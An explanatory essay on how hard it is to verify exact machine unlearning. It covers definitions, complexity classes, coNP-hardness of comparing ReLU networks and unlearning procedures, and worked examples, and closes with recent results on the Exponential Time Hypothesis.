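# How hard it is to verify exact machine unlearning, and what can still be certified

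## What exact unlearning is and what there is to verify

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained machine-learning model. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work responded to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which people can in certain circumstances require an organisation to erase data about them. Requests to remove data also arise in research. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email in which UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. By then researchers had trained thousands of models on the collection.

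A person who asks for such a deletion, or an authority acting for that person, may want evidence that it happened. How hard that evidence is to get depends on what it must establish. Exact unlearning is the strictest standard. It requires the model to be as it would have been if the deleted data had never entered training. Srivastava (2025) states in *The Fundamental Limits of LLM Unlearning* that exact unlearning is coNP-hard for transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. Understanding that statement requires a precise definition of exact unlearning and a little complexity theory.

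### Why deleting the record is not enough

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch. Each shift depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier batches. When training ends, no weight corresponds to any single record. If the provider then erases a record from its disks, the weights don't change.

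Some models do not have this problem. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, give the example of k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new item by looking up the most similar stored examples. The stored examples are the model, so erasing one from storage also removes it from the model.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a memorization score, due to Feldman, that measures how much a single record matters to a network. The network is trained many times with the record and many times without it, and the score is how much more often the models trained with the record predict its label. In the paper's example, a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair". A network trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair" for it, but a network trained without it would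 not, so the score is high. A correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat scores near zero, because the network can learn the same answer from the other cats in the data. A record with a low score may still have changed the model's answers on other inputs, and it will almost certainly have changed the weights.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

D is the whole training set. The forget set F is the part of D to be removed, and the retain set R is the rest. The retrained model is what the provider would get by running the same training program from scratch on R alone. It is the reference for all the definitions that follow.

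Two honest retrainings on identical data can still produce different models. Training programs use random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the order of the batches, so a different random seed gives slightly different weights, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out. The data and the program determine only a probability distribution over models, that is, how likely each possible file of weights is to come out. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning as an equality of distributions. For every D and every F, the unlearning procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining on R. Ginart and colleagues set the same condition in 2019 for the removal of a single record. Exactness means equality of two files only if training uses no randomness, because each distribution then contains a single model.

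Exactness is thus a property of a procedure, so a single file of weights cannot be exact. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, states the condition on distributions and then treats it as equivalent to the condition that retraining could have produced the unlearned model. The second condition is weaker. A loaded die that always lands on four produces only results that a fair die could produce, but its distribution of results is different.

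The definition does not require the model to fail on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star, taken from data with many other circles but few other stars. A model retrained without these three examples still classifies the circles correctly but gets the star wrong, and an exactly unlearned model should do the same. Yoon and colleagues make a related point about language models, where many benchmarks count a failure to reproduce the reference answer as successful forgetting. A model that refuses every question on the subject gets a perfect score on such a benchmark, although it may be further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning.

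The two papers agree on the definition but not on the name. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion judged against retraining, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples of it that nobody listed. A certificate of deletion needs the version judged against retraining, because without a listed forget set there is no retain set and no retrained model to compare with.

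An exact method always exists, because the provider can retrain without the deleted record. Ginart and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is reaching the same distribution with less computation. One way is to split the training data into shards and train a separate small model on each, so that the provider retrains only the model whose shard held the record. Another is to save copies of the network during training, go back to the last copy made before the record was first used, and continue from there without it. This saves nothing if the record was in the first batch. Brimhall and colleagues knew of no exact method for neural networks that works without any retraining.

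Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. The distribution of unlearned models must only lie within a chosen tolerance of the distribution of retrained ones, under a chosen measure of distance. That distance may concern the weights or only the outputs. Certified removal, the best-known version, bounds it with two parameters, ε and δ. Many methods called approximate unlearning have no proved bound, and Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, label these "heuristic" to distinguish them from certified ones.

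### Who checks, and with what access

A deletion involves three parties: the person who asks for their data to be deleted, the provider who trained and holds the model and carries out the deletion, and the verifier who checks the provider's claim. Xue and colleagues note that the verifier may be the person who made the request, or a regulator or outside auditor acting on that person's behalf.

Verifiers have very different levels of access. The person usually knows their own record and can query the model, but sees only its outputs, which is called black-box access. A verifier with white-box access also has the file of weights, and can run the model privately and inspect its inner layers. The fullest access covers the training record: the data, the code, the random seeds, and any intermediate copies of the weights. Only the provider has this by default, and it is the access providers are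 least willing to grant, because the record contains other people's data and often trade secrets.

More access lets a verifier check new properties, as well as check the same ones more accurately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model, one can build another that gives identical outputs on every input but whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the original model from before the deletion, connected to the output by weights of zero. A verifier who can only query the two models cannot tell them apart, however many queries it sends, but one who can inspect the weights can.

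### Three checks on one stored average

A verifier might mean any of three things by "check the deletion", and a very small model can show the difference. Suppose a provider stores 1,000 numbers and publishes their average, which is 50. One person then withdraws their number, 149.9. The provider can add up the other 999 numbers again and divide by 999, or it can multiply the old average by 1,000, subtract 149.9 and divide by 999. Both methods give 49.9, so the second deletes the number exactly with almost no computation.

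Real models can work this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build image classifiers on fixed features, with a final layer that depends on the training data only through stored sums. In 2,400 deletion requests, subtracting the deleted data's contribution from the sums and rechecking a few choices gave the same model as retraining, up to rounding error. When the features are written by hand, the guarantee covers every weight, but the classifier is right on only 49% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With features from a large pretrained network, it reaches 98%, but the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train that network.

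The procedure check tests whether a given result came from running a stated procedure on stated data with stated randomness. For the average, the verifier takes the record, repeats the subtraction and compares the result with the published 49.9. This needs the fullest access, or some substitute for it, and takes about as much computation as the procedure itself. It does not establish that the procedure is a good one. A provider that said it would delete numbers by rounding the average down, and then did so, would pass the check.

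The behaviour check asks whether two given models produce the same output on every possible input. Suppose the average is used as a threshold, so that the model takes a whole number and outputs "yes" if it is larger than the average and "no" otherwise. The old threshold, 50, and the new one, 49.9, then disagree only on the number 50. A verifier who tried every whole number from 1 to 49 and from 51 to a million would find no difference. Thresholds of 49.7 and 49.9 agree on all whole numbers, although their files differ. Two thresholds are easy to compare, because they disagree only if some whole number is above one but not the other. Neural networks have no such shortcut, and the hardness theorems for network equivalence concern this check.

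The distribution check tests whether two randomized procedures produce the same distribution over models. To add randomness to the average example, suppose the provider tosses a coin before publishing and adds 0.1 for heads or subtracts 0.1 for tails. Retraining without the withdrawn number now gives 50.0 or 49.8, each with probability one half. A deletion procedure that always publishes 50.0 is not exact, even though retraining could also give 50.0. A verifier cannot detect this from a single result and has to observe many runs or analyze the program. Many runs of a real network take a lot of compute. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones, which was feasible because the networks were small.

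The same coin shows why one check cannot replace another. An honest provider can fail a behaviour check against a retrained reference, because two honest retrainings may produce thresholds of 50.0 and 49.8, which give different outputs for the input 50. A dishonest provider that deletes nothing can pass the same check if the coin comes up tails, because it then publishes 49.9, which gives the same output as a retrained threshold of 49.8 for every whole number.

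Someone can prove once that subtracting the number and tossing a fresh coin gives the same distribution as retraining. After that, a verifier who knows that the provider ran this procedure, with a fair coin and on the right numbers, doesn't need to check the distribution. Liu says of exact methods built from separate shards that "the algorithm is the proof". That holds for anyone who can be sure that the algorithm ran. The person whose data are at stake normally can't be sure of that, and must rely on someone else to check the procedure.

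Verifying that unlearning was exact does not show that the deletion kept the person's data private. In the averaging example, before the coin was added, anyone who saw both averages could compute 1,000 × 50 − 999 × 49.9 and recover the deleted value, 149.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the same leak in small classifiers chosen to overfit. An attacker with both the old and the new model scored 0.9998 at picking out a single deleted record, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance.

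### Complexity theory: the cost of "yes" and the cost of "no"

Complexity theory classifies problems by the number of steps a computer needs to solve them. It deals mainly with decision problems, each of which is an endless family of questions with yes-or-no answers. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, such as

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y).

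The question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Here, setting both x and y to true works. With a fourth condition, "and (not x or not y)", no assignment works, because each of the four possible assignments breaks one of the conditions.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat such algorithms as feasible and call the class of problems that have one P. The obvious algorithm for SAT tries all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables. At a billion steps a second, 60² steps take a few millionths of a second, while 2⁶⁰ steps take over 36 years. By convention, an algorithm's time for length n is its worst case, meaning its time on the slowest input of that length, even if it is fast on nearly all the others.

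NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. For a formula with 300 variables, it is a list of 300 values. Finding the list may take very long, but anyone who has it can substitute the values and check that every condition holds.

In the class coNP, the "no" answers have short proofs instead. Take the question "does this formula have no solution?" If the answer is no, a single solution proves it. If the answer is yes, the proof has to rule out every possible assignment, and a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

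Sometimes a single argument covers all the cases. In the four-condition formula above, the first two conditions force y to be true whatever x is, and the last two force it to be false, so there is no solution. But researchers have proved that for some families of formulas, step-by-step arguments of this type grow exponentially long. Whether NP equals coNP depends on whether some better proof system would give every unsolvable formula a short refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this question as unresolved, along with whether P equals NP. Most specialists expect all three classes to differ, so "this formula has no solution" seems to lack a short proof in general, but nobody has proved that it does.

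Likewise, in the behaviour check, a single input is enough to prove that two models differ, as the number 50 was for the two thresholds, but proving that they agree means ruling out a difference on every input. A formula has no solution exactly when it gives the same result as an always-false formula on every assignment, so a general method for checking that two formulas behave alike would also detect every unsolvable formula.

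That last step is a reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a problem is hard, one therefore has to translate a known hard problem into it. Translating the problem into a hard one doesn't show that it is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

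A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore put all of NP into P. Cook and Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. So is 3-SAT, the restricted form in which each condition joins at most three variables or their negations. CoNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP, and deciding whether a formula has no solution is coNP-complete. Hardness is only a lower limit on difficulty, so a coNP-hard problem may lie outside coNP and be harder than anything in it.

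All these labels refer to the worst case over a whole family of instances. If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every SAT instance in polynomial time, but a particular formula may still be easy.

A proof that P and NP differ would also not establish how slow the best algorithm for 3-SAT must be. It would rule out running times such as n² and n¹⁰⁰ but still allow 2 to the power √n, which is far below 2ⁿ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, assumes that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2 to the power cn steps on the worst formulas with n variables. If the ETH is true, P and NP differ, but they could differ even if it is false. Theorists use it when they want a specific lower limit on running time rather than just "not polynomial", and Srivastava relies on it for a limit on how fast approximate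 unlearning can be.

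## The theorems that make exact verification hard

Srivastava presented the coNP-hardness result at a workshop on trust in language models at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. A second result presented there is that approximate unlearning needs Ω(T^(1−o(1))) time if the ETH is true. The Ω marks a lower limit that ignores constant factors, and the exponent approaches 1 as T grows. Srivastava also announces a protocol, Recursive Sketch-and-Freeze, that reaches these limits, and offers the results as tools for checking compliance with the GDPR and California's privacy law. The abstract leaves out the decision problem, any reduction and the definition of T, so its readers have to work out what the two results could mean.

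### What can be coNP-hard about unlearning

Producing an exactly unlearned model is almost certainly not coNP-hard for training as providers practise it, although the hardness result, read literally, means that it is. A provider can carry out any unlearning task by retraining on the retain set, which takes no longer than the original training. Training runs in polynomial time because it makes a set number of passes over the data, with a set amount of arithmetic for each example. If producing the model were coNP-hard, a polynomial-time translation could turn any logical formula into an unlearning task whose result revealed whether the formula had a solution. Translating a formula and retraining once would then recognise unsolvable formulas in polynomial time, with some help from random numbers, and hardly any specialist thinks that is possible.

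Finding the weights with the lowest possible error is NP-hard even for very small networks, but retraining doesn't require it. Providers' training programs stop after a certain number of steps, whatever the weights are at that point, and the definition of exact unlearning compares the unlearned model with the output of that same program.

The hardness must therefore lie in answering a yes-or-no question about models or procedures that somebody else supplies, which makes it a result about verification. How long it takes to produce an unlearned model is a separate question. *When to Forget?*, by Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, proves upper and lower limits on the time the most efficient unlearning algorithm takes on the most difficult strongly convex objective. The error surface of a strongly convex objective is a bowl with a single lowest point, unlike that of a neural network.

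The time limit for approximate unlearning doesn't make it infeasible under either plausible meaning of T. T most likely means the time, or the number of steps, that retraining takes, in which case approximate unlearning would take nearly as long as retraining. If T is a million steps and the exponent is 0.99, the limit is about 870,000 steps, which a provider that could train the model could also run. Useful savings are still possible because the limit ignores constant factors. For example, a provider that splits its data into 20 shards and retrains only one does about a twentieth of the work, and T/20 is still proportional to T. If T is instead the length of the text that the transformer reads, the limit is roughly the time it takes to read the text once.

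### Comparing two networks on every input

The theorems behind the behaviour check are much better documented. They concern ReLU networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

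Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. The problem becomes coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more.

Both halves start with the verifier running the two networks side by side and subtracting one output from the other. The resulting difference network is also a ReLU network with the same number of hidden layers, and it outputs zero everywhere exactly when the two original networks agree on every input.

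With one hidden layer, the difference network has the form

f(x) = B + a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Each term is constant on one side of the surface where its weighted sum is zero and sloped on the other, so it creases the function along that surface. Two creases can cancel only if they lie in exactly the same place. The algorithm therefore groups the units that share a crease and adds up the changes of slope within each group. If any total is nonzero, the function bends at that crease and cannot be zero everywhere. If all the creases cancel, the function is affine, and evaluating it at n+1 suitably chosen points, where n is the number of inputs, shows whether it is zero everywhere.

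For example, suppose one network computes ReLU(2x − 2) and another computes 2·ReLU(x − 1). Their weights differ, but both functions bend only at x = 1, where their slopes increase by 2, so the difference between them is a straight line. That difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the networks agree on every input.

This method fails when the network has a second hidden layer. The units in that layer receive functions that already have creases from the first layer, so their own creases change direction from one region of the input space to the next. These creases can also start and stop, and there may be exponentially many regions to search.

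The problem still belongs to coNP, because the answer "no, they differ" has a short proof. As the proof, Stargalla and colleagues use a list of the units that are switched on in some region where the difference is not zero. A computer can work out the region and its linear function from this list in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem is coNP-hard by translating satisfiability into it.

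### A formula turned into a network

In a slightly simplified version of their translation, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, one for each variable of the formula, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. A literal is a variable or its negation. "x₁" has the value x₁, and "not x₁" has the value 1 − x₁. No condition uses the same variable twice.

Each condition of the formula gets one unit:

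v = ReLU(1 − sum of the values of its literals).

If the inputs are all exactly 0 or 1, v is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails. A penalty then measures how far the inputs are from being whole numbers. For each variable it adds min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's output is

N(x) = ReLU(1 − sum of all v − sum of all min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ)).

If the formula has a solution, then at that solution every v is 0 and the penalty is 0, so N outputs 1. If it has no solution, N outputs 0 on every input, including fractional ones. Rounding each number in an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a true-or-false assignment, which must break some condition. All of that condition's literals are 0 after rounding, so before rounding their sum was at most the total distance the numbers moved, which is the penalty. That condition's unit therefore outputs at least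 1 minus the penalty. The units and the penalty then add up to at least 1, so N outputs 0.

The four-condition formula from the introduction to complexity theory, with x₁ and x₂ for its two variables, has the conditions (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂). Their units are

- ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The table gives the result at six inputs, first for the whole formula and then with the last condition dropped.

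| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum of v, four conditions | Penalty | N, four conditions | N, last condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

With all four conditions, N is 0 at these inputs and everywhere else in the square. Dropping the last condition makes (1, 1) a solution, and N(1, 1) = 1. The row for (0.5, 0.5) shows why the penalty is necessary. All four units output 0 at that point, as if every condition held, because half-true literals add up to 1. Without the penalty, N would be 1 there even though the formula has no solution.

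On inputs between 0 and 1, min(x, 1 − x) equals x − ReLU(2x − 1), so ReLU units can compute the penalty too. The whole network has two hidden layers, the first with one unit for each condition and two for each variable, and the second with a single unit. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 conditions becomes a network of 1,801 units, which is tiny by current standards. The original construction by Stargalla and colleagues works for all real inputs, not just those between 0 and 1, and its weights are all 0, ±1 or ±2, so the difficulty doesn't depend on very large or very precise weights.

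So far we have compared N with a network that always outputs zero. For deletion, the reference is a retrained model M. Suppose M takes 300 numbers between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of 300 pixels. A provider supplies a network that runs M and N side by side and adds their outputs, and claims that this network, M + N, behaves exactly like M. The claim is true exactly when the formula inside N has no solution, so any general method for checking such claims would also solve satisfiability.

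Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this works for any target functions that ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers can compute, provided those networks can be written down in polynomial time. Deciding whether a given network computes the target function is then coNP-hard. The proof adds a hard network to the target's network.

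The verifier in this example has both weight files and can inspect every unit, so white-box access doesn't remove the difficulty. Trying random inputs doesn't help much either, because N can be positive only on inputs that round to a solution. If a formula with 300 variables has one solution, those inputs make up at most 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the input range.

Transformers also contain attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But each block of a transformer includes a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, and a model stacks many blocks. Given a text made of the words "true" and "false", such a stack should be able to evaluate a formula much as N does. Comparing two transformers on every text is therefore probably no easier than comparing two ReLU networks, and this comparison may be the problem behind Srivastava's coNP-hardness result.

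### Allowing small differences

A regulator might count retrained and unlearned models as equivalent if their outputs always differ by less than some tolerance ε. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that checking this looser standard is also coNP-complete, for all the usual measures of distance between two lists of outputs.

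The proof starts from an earlier result by Katz and colleagues, who showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that meets others. Teuber and colleagues build a second network that copies the first and adds an amount to its output. This amount reaches ε exactly on the inputs that meet all the constraints, so the two networks are equivalent within ε only if no such input exists.

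The network N gives the same conclusion more directly. It outputs either 0 on every input or 1 on at least one. If the verifier tolerates differences below ε, the provider can add 2ε·N to the retrained model instead of N. The provider's model then either matches the retrained model on every input or differs from it by 2ε on at least one. A larger tolerance only requires a larger multiple of N.

Comparing only the top-scoring label doesn't help in general either. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.5 and "dog" a score of 0 on every input. Adding N to the score for "dog" changes the label on some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

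Programs for this check exist, and Teuber and colleagues timed theirs on small networks. Four of their test pairs came from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and had five inputs. The program took between 85 and 327 seconds to prove that the networks in a pair agreed to within 0.05 on selected regions of the input space. An earlier method, based on integer programming, reached the three-hour limit on three of the four pairs. For classifiers of 64-pixel images of handwritten digits, proving that the top label always agreed within a region took between 13 and 707 seconds. Proving agreement to a tighter tolerance took longer.

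Finding differences was faster than proving agreement. In 900 tests on regions where the networks disagreed somewhere, the program found a disagreement within the two-minute limit in 890. Successful searches took 2.7 seconds on average. The tests favoured the program in one respect, because Teuber and colleagues centred each region on an input where they already knew the networks differed. Still, the results fit the pattern expected of a coNP problem.

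### Few inputs and narrow layers

The worked reduction uses one network input for each variable of the formula. So if the ETH is true, no algorithm can always compare two networks with n inputs in time 2^o(n), meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Stargalla and colleagues derive the same lower bound for the closely related question of whether a network's function bends anywhere.

Verification gets easier when the model takes few inputs, but only up to a point. Each unit in the first hidden layer cuts the input space in two along a flat surface. With d inputs, n such cuts produce at most about nᵈ cells. The units of the second hidden layer can cut each cell again, which makes at most about n²ᵈ pieces. Inside each piece the difference between two networks is linear, so a computer can quickly check whether it is zero. The brute-force method lists all the pieces and checks each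 one.

With 100 units in each layer, the bound is 10⁸ pieces for two inputs, 10²⁰ for five and 10²⁵⁶ for the 64 pixels of a small digit image. Real networks usually have far fewer pieces than the bound, which is why Teuber and colleagues' program could handle networks with five inputs in minutes.

The number of inputs, d, is in the exponent of these bounds, and Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better if the ETH is true. For networks with two or more hidden layers, a general test for the zero function cannot run in time f(d)·N^o(d) for any function f, where N is now the length of the network's description. This rules out a running time of 2ᵈ·N³, for instance, which would be manageable for small d. If N is 1,000 and d is 10, 2ᵈ·N³ is about 10¹² steps, whereas Nᵈ is 10³⁰. Brute force is therefore essentially the best possible method in terms of how running time depends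 on the number of inputs.

Their proof has to encode more in each input than "true" or "false". It translates a problem about graphs, which consist of nodes and edges joining some of them. Every node has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has just one input per colour, whose value selects a node of that colour. The nodes are labelled with whole numbers chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes, and the network can add a point for each selected pair that is joined by an edge.

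For three colours, the network has three inputs, however many nodes the graph has. It adds one point for each input that matches a node and one for each pair that matches an edge. The total is 6 if the selected nodes form a triangle. If the graph has no such triangle, the total never exceeds 5, even on inputs that match no node exactly. Passing the total minus 5 through one more ReLU unit therefore gives a network that is zero everywhere exactly when the graph has no such triangle.

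Restricting the width of the layers doesn't make the problem easy either. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks that take a single number between 0 and 1 and have only a few units in each layer, but as many layers as needed. They encode a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of that number, using 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, true" becomes 0.11 in base 4, or 5/16, and "true, false" becomes 0.13, or 7/16. Using only 1 and 3 leaves a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, and the network's output can change gradually across that gap. In binary, the numbers that start with 0 and those that start with 1 meet at one half, so the output would have to jump there, which is impossible for a ReLU network.

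The network reads the first digit, checks whether it satisfies the current condition, moves it to the end of the number, and reads the next one. After checking all the digits, it starts on the next condition. Three units per layer are enough for this. It is therefore coNP-complete to decide whether a width-3 network's output stays within one half of zero on all properly encoded inputs.

This width-3 result covers only the 2ⁿ encoded inputs for n variables, but a behaviour check covers every number between 0 and 1, most of which encode nothing. Bournez and colleagues handle these other inputs by adding a function that is zero only on the valid encodings and in tiny neighbourhoods around certain shorter ones. Carrying its value through the layers takes one more unit, which brings the width to 4. The network's output reaches 0 somewhere between 0 and 1 if the formula has a solution, and is at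 least 1/2 everywhere if it doesn't. One further unit, ReLU(1/2 − output), makes the result zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution. Comparing width-4 networks on all inputs from 0 to 1 is therefore coNP-hard.

At width 1, the corresponding problems have polynomial-time algorithms. For inputs from the whole range, widths 2 and 3 remain open.

Bournez and colleagues use networks with one input and a number of layers that grows with the formula, while Froese and colleagues use networks with a fixed number of layers and a growing number of inputs. The brute-force method runs in polynomial time if the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, and the two sets of results show that fixing only one of them is not enough in general.

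### Comparing two procedures

Exactness is a property of procedures, not of single models, so the distribution check needs hardness results of its own.

Once the data are fixed, a training program turns random bits into a file of weights. Theorists describe such a program as a circuit, a network of logical operations. The distribution check compares two circuits to determine whether each possible output has the same probability under both.

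This too is at least as hard as recognising unsolvable formulas. Suppose a provider's deletion program starts by drawing 300 random bits. If the bits satisfy a certain formula with 300 variables, the program publishes the old model unchanged. Otherwise it retrains on the retain set. If the formula has no solution, the program always retrains, so it is exact. If the formula has at least one solution, the program sometimes publishes the old model, so it is not exact, assuming that the old model and the retrained ones have different distributions. Deciding whether the program is exact therefore means deciding whether the formula has a solution.

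Under this reading, Srivastava's hardness result is true and easy to prove. It is coNP-hard to decide whether a given unlearning procedure for a transformer is exact. The proof uses almost nothing specific to transformers and applies to any model whose distribution changes when the data are deleted.

Verifying that two distributions are exactly equal is probably even harder, because there may be no short proof that they differ, as there is for two models that behave differently. For example, suppose a program draws a random assignment and outputs 1 if it satisfies a given formula and 0 if it doesn't. Its output has the same distribution as a fair coin if and only if exactly half of all assignments satisfy the formula. Showing some satisfying assignments doesn't settle this, and nobody knows a general short proof for either answer.

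Every comparison of two circuits comes down to an exact count of this type. Run the first circuit twice, and let p be the probability that its two outputs are the same. Let q be the same probability for the second circuit, and let r be the probability that one run of each gives the same output. The distributions are equal exactly when

p + q − 2r = 0,

because the left side is the sum, over all outputs, of the squared difference between their two probabilities. In the earlier averaging example, retraining gave 50.0 or 49.8 with equal probability, and a faulty procedure always gave 50.0. Here p is 1/2, q is 1 and r is 1/2, so the result is 1/2 and the procedures differ. For real circuits, each of the three probabilities is a number of successful combinations of random bits divided by a number of all combinations. Theorists call the class of questions about whether two such counts are exactly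 equal C₌P. It contains coNP, and most specialists believe it to be larger.

Exact equality is hard to verify because it can depend on a very small difference. If the formula in the provider's program has one solution, the program publishes the old model with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, which is too small to matter to anyone asking for deletion. It is more useful to ask whether two distributions are close or clearly different, and to leave the cases in between undecided.

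Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan determined the difficulty of this version in 1997. They measured the difference by statistical distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same output. In the averaging example it is 1/2. In their problem, the distance between two circuits' distributions is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, and the task is to say which.

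They proved that this problem is complete for a class called statistical zero knowledge. This class contains the problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince an ordinary verifier of the answer while revealing almost nothing else. To check that two circuits are far apart, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one, runs it, and asks the prover which circuit produced the output. The best possible guess is right with probability (1 + distance)/2, which is above 5/6 if the distance exceeds 2/3 and below 2/3 if the distance is under 1/3. Over many rounds, the verifier can tell these cases apart.

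The prover's answers reveal almost nothing only if they almost always match what the verifier already knows. Sahai and Vadhan therefore first transform the circuits so that a large distance becomes nearly 1 and a small one nearly 0. Their transformation also works for other thresholds, as long as the square of the upper one is greater than the lower one. A regulator could accept distances below 0.01 and reject those above 0.2, since 0.2² is 0.04. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 do not meet the condition, because 0.6² is only 0.36.

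The class also contains the opposite question, so a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a verifier that two distributions are close. The problem with a gap is therefore very unlikely to be coNP-hard, since that would make several complexity classes equal that specialists believe are different. But the gap does not make the problem easy. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also make it feasible to determine which numbers are squares modulo the product of two large secret primes, which would break some encryption schemes.

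## What worst-case hardness rules out and what it leaves open

If P and NP differ, no program can compare every pair of networks both quickly and correctly. A verifier usually has one particular pair to check, and may be satisfied with less than a full comparison. The hardness results depend on these assumptions:

- The networks can be any networks at all, including ones that someone designed to be hard to compare.
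- The verifier has the two files of weights and no other help.
- The networks must agree on every possible input.
- The verifier must give the right answer however small the difference is.
- P ≠ NP, so the hardest problems in NP and coNP have no fast algorithm.
- NP ≠ coNP, so networks that agree do not always have a short proof that they do.

### Which conjectures still stand

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*. Nobody has proved NP ≠ coNP either, since that would also prove P ≠ NP. A fast algorithm for a yes-or-no question also answers the opposite question, so if P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP.

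If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could compare any two networks. If P and NP differed but NP equalled coNP, the comparison would still be slow in the worst case. However, whenever two networks agreed, there would be a short proof that they did, and a provider that knew the proof could attach it to a certificate.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave P ≠ NP a probability of 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point when the same companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Another theorist, Lance Fortnow, does not expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

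The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which several bounds in the previous section assume, is therefore false. OpenAI announced an algorithm in October 2026 that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared in the same week. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time on a formula with n variables is

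2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, whereas the ETH requires it to grow in proportion to n.

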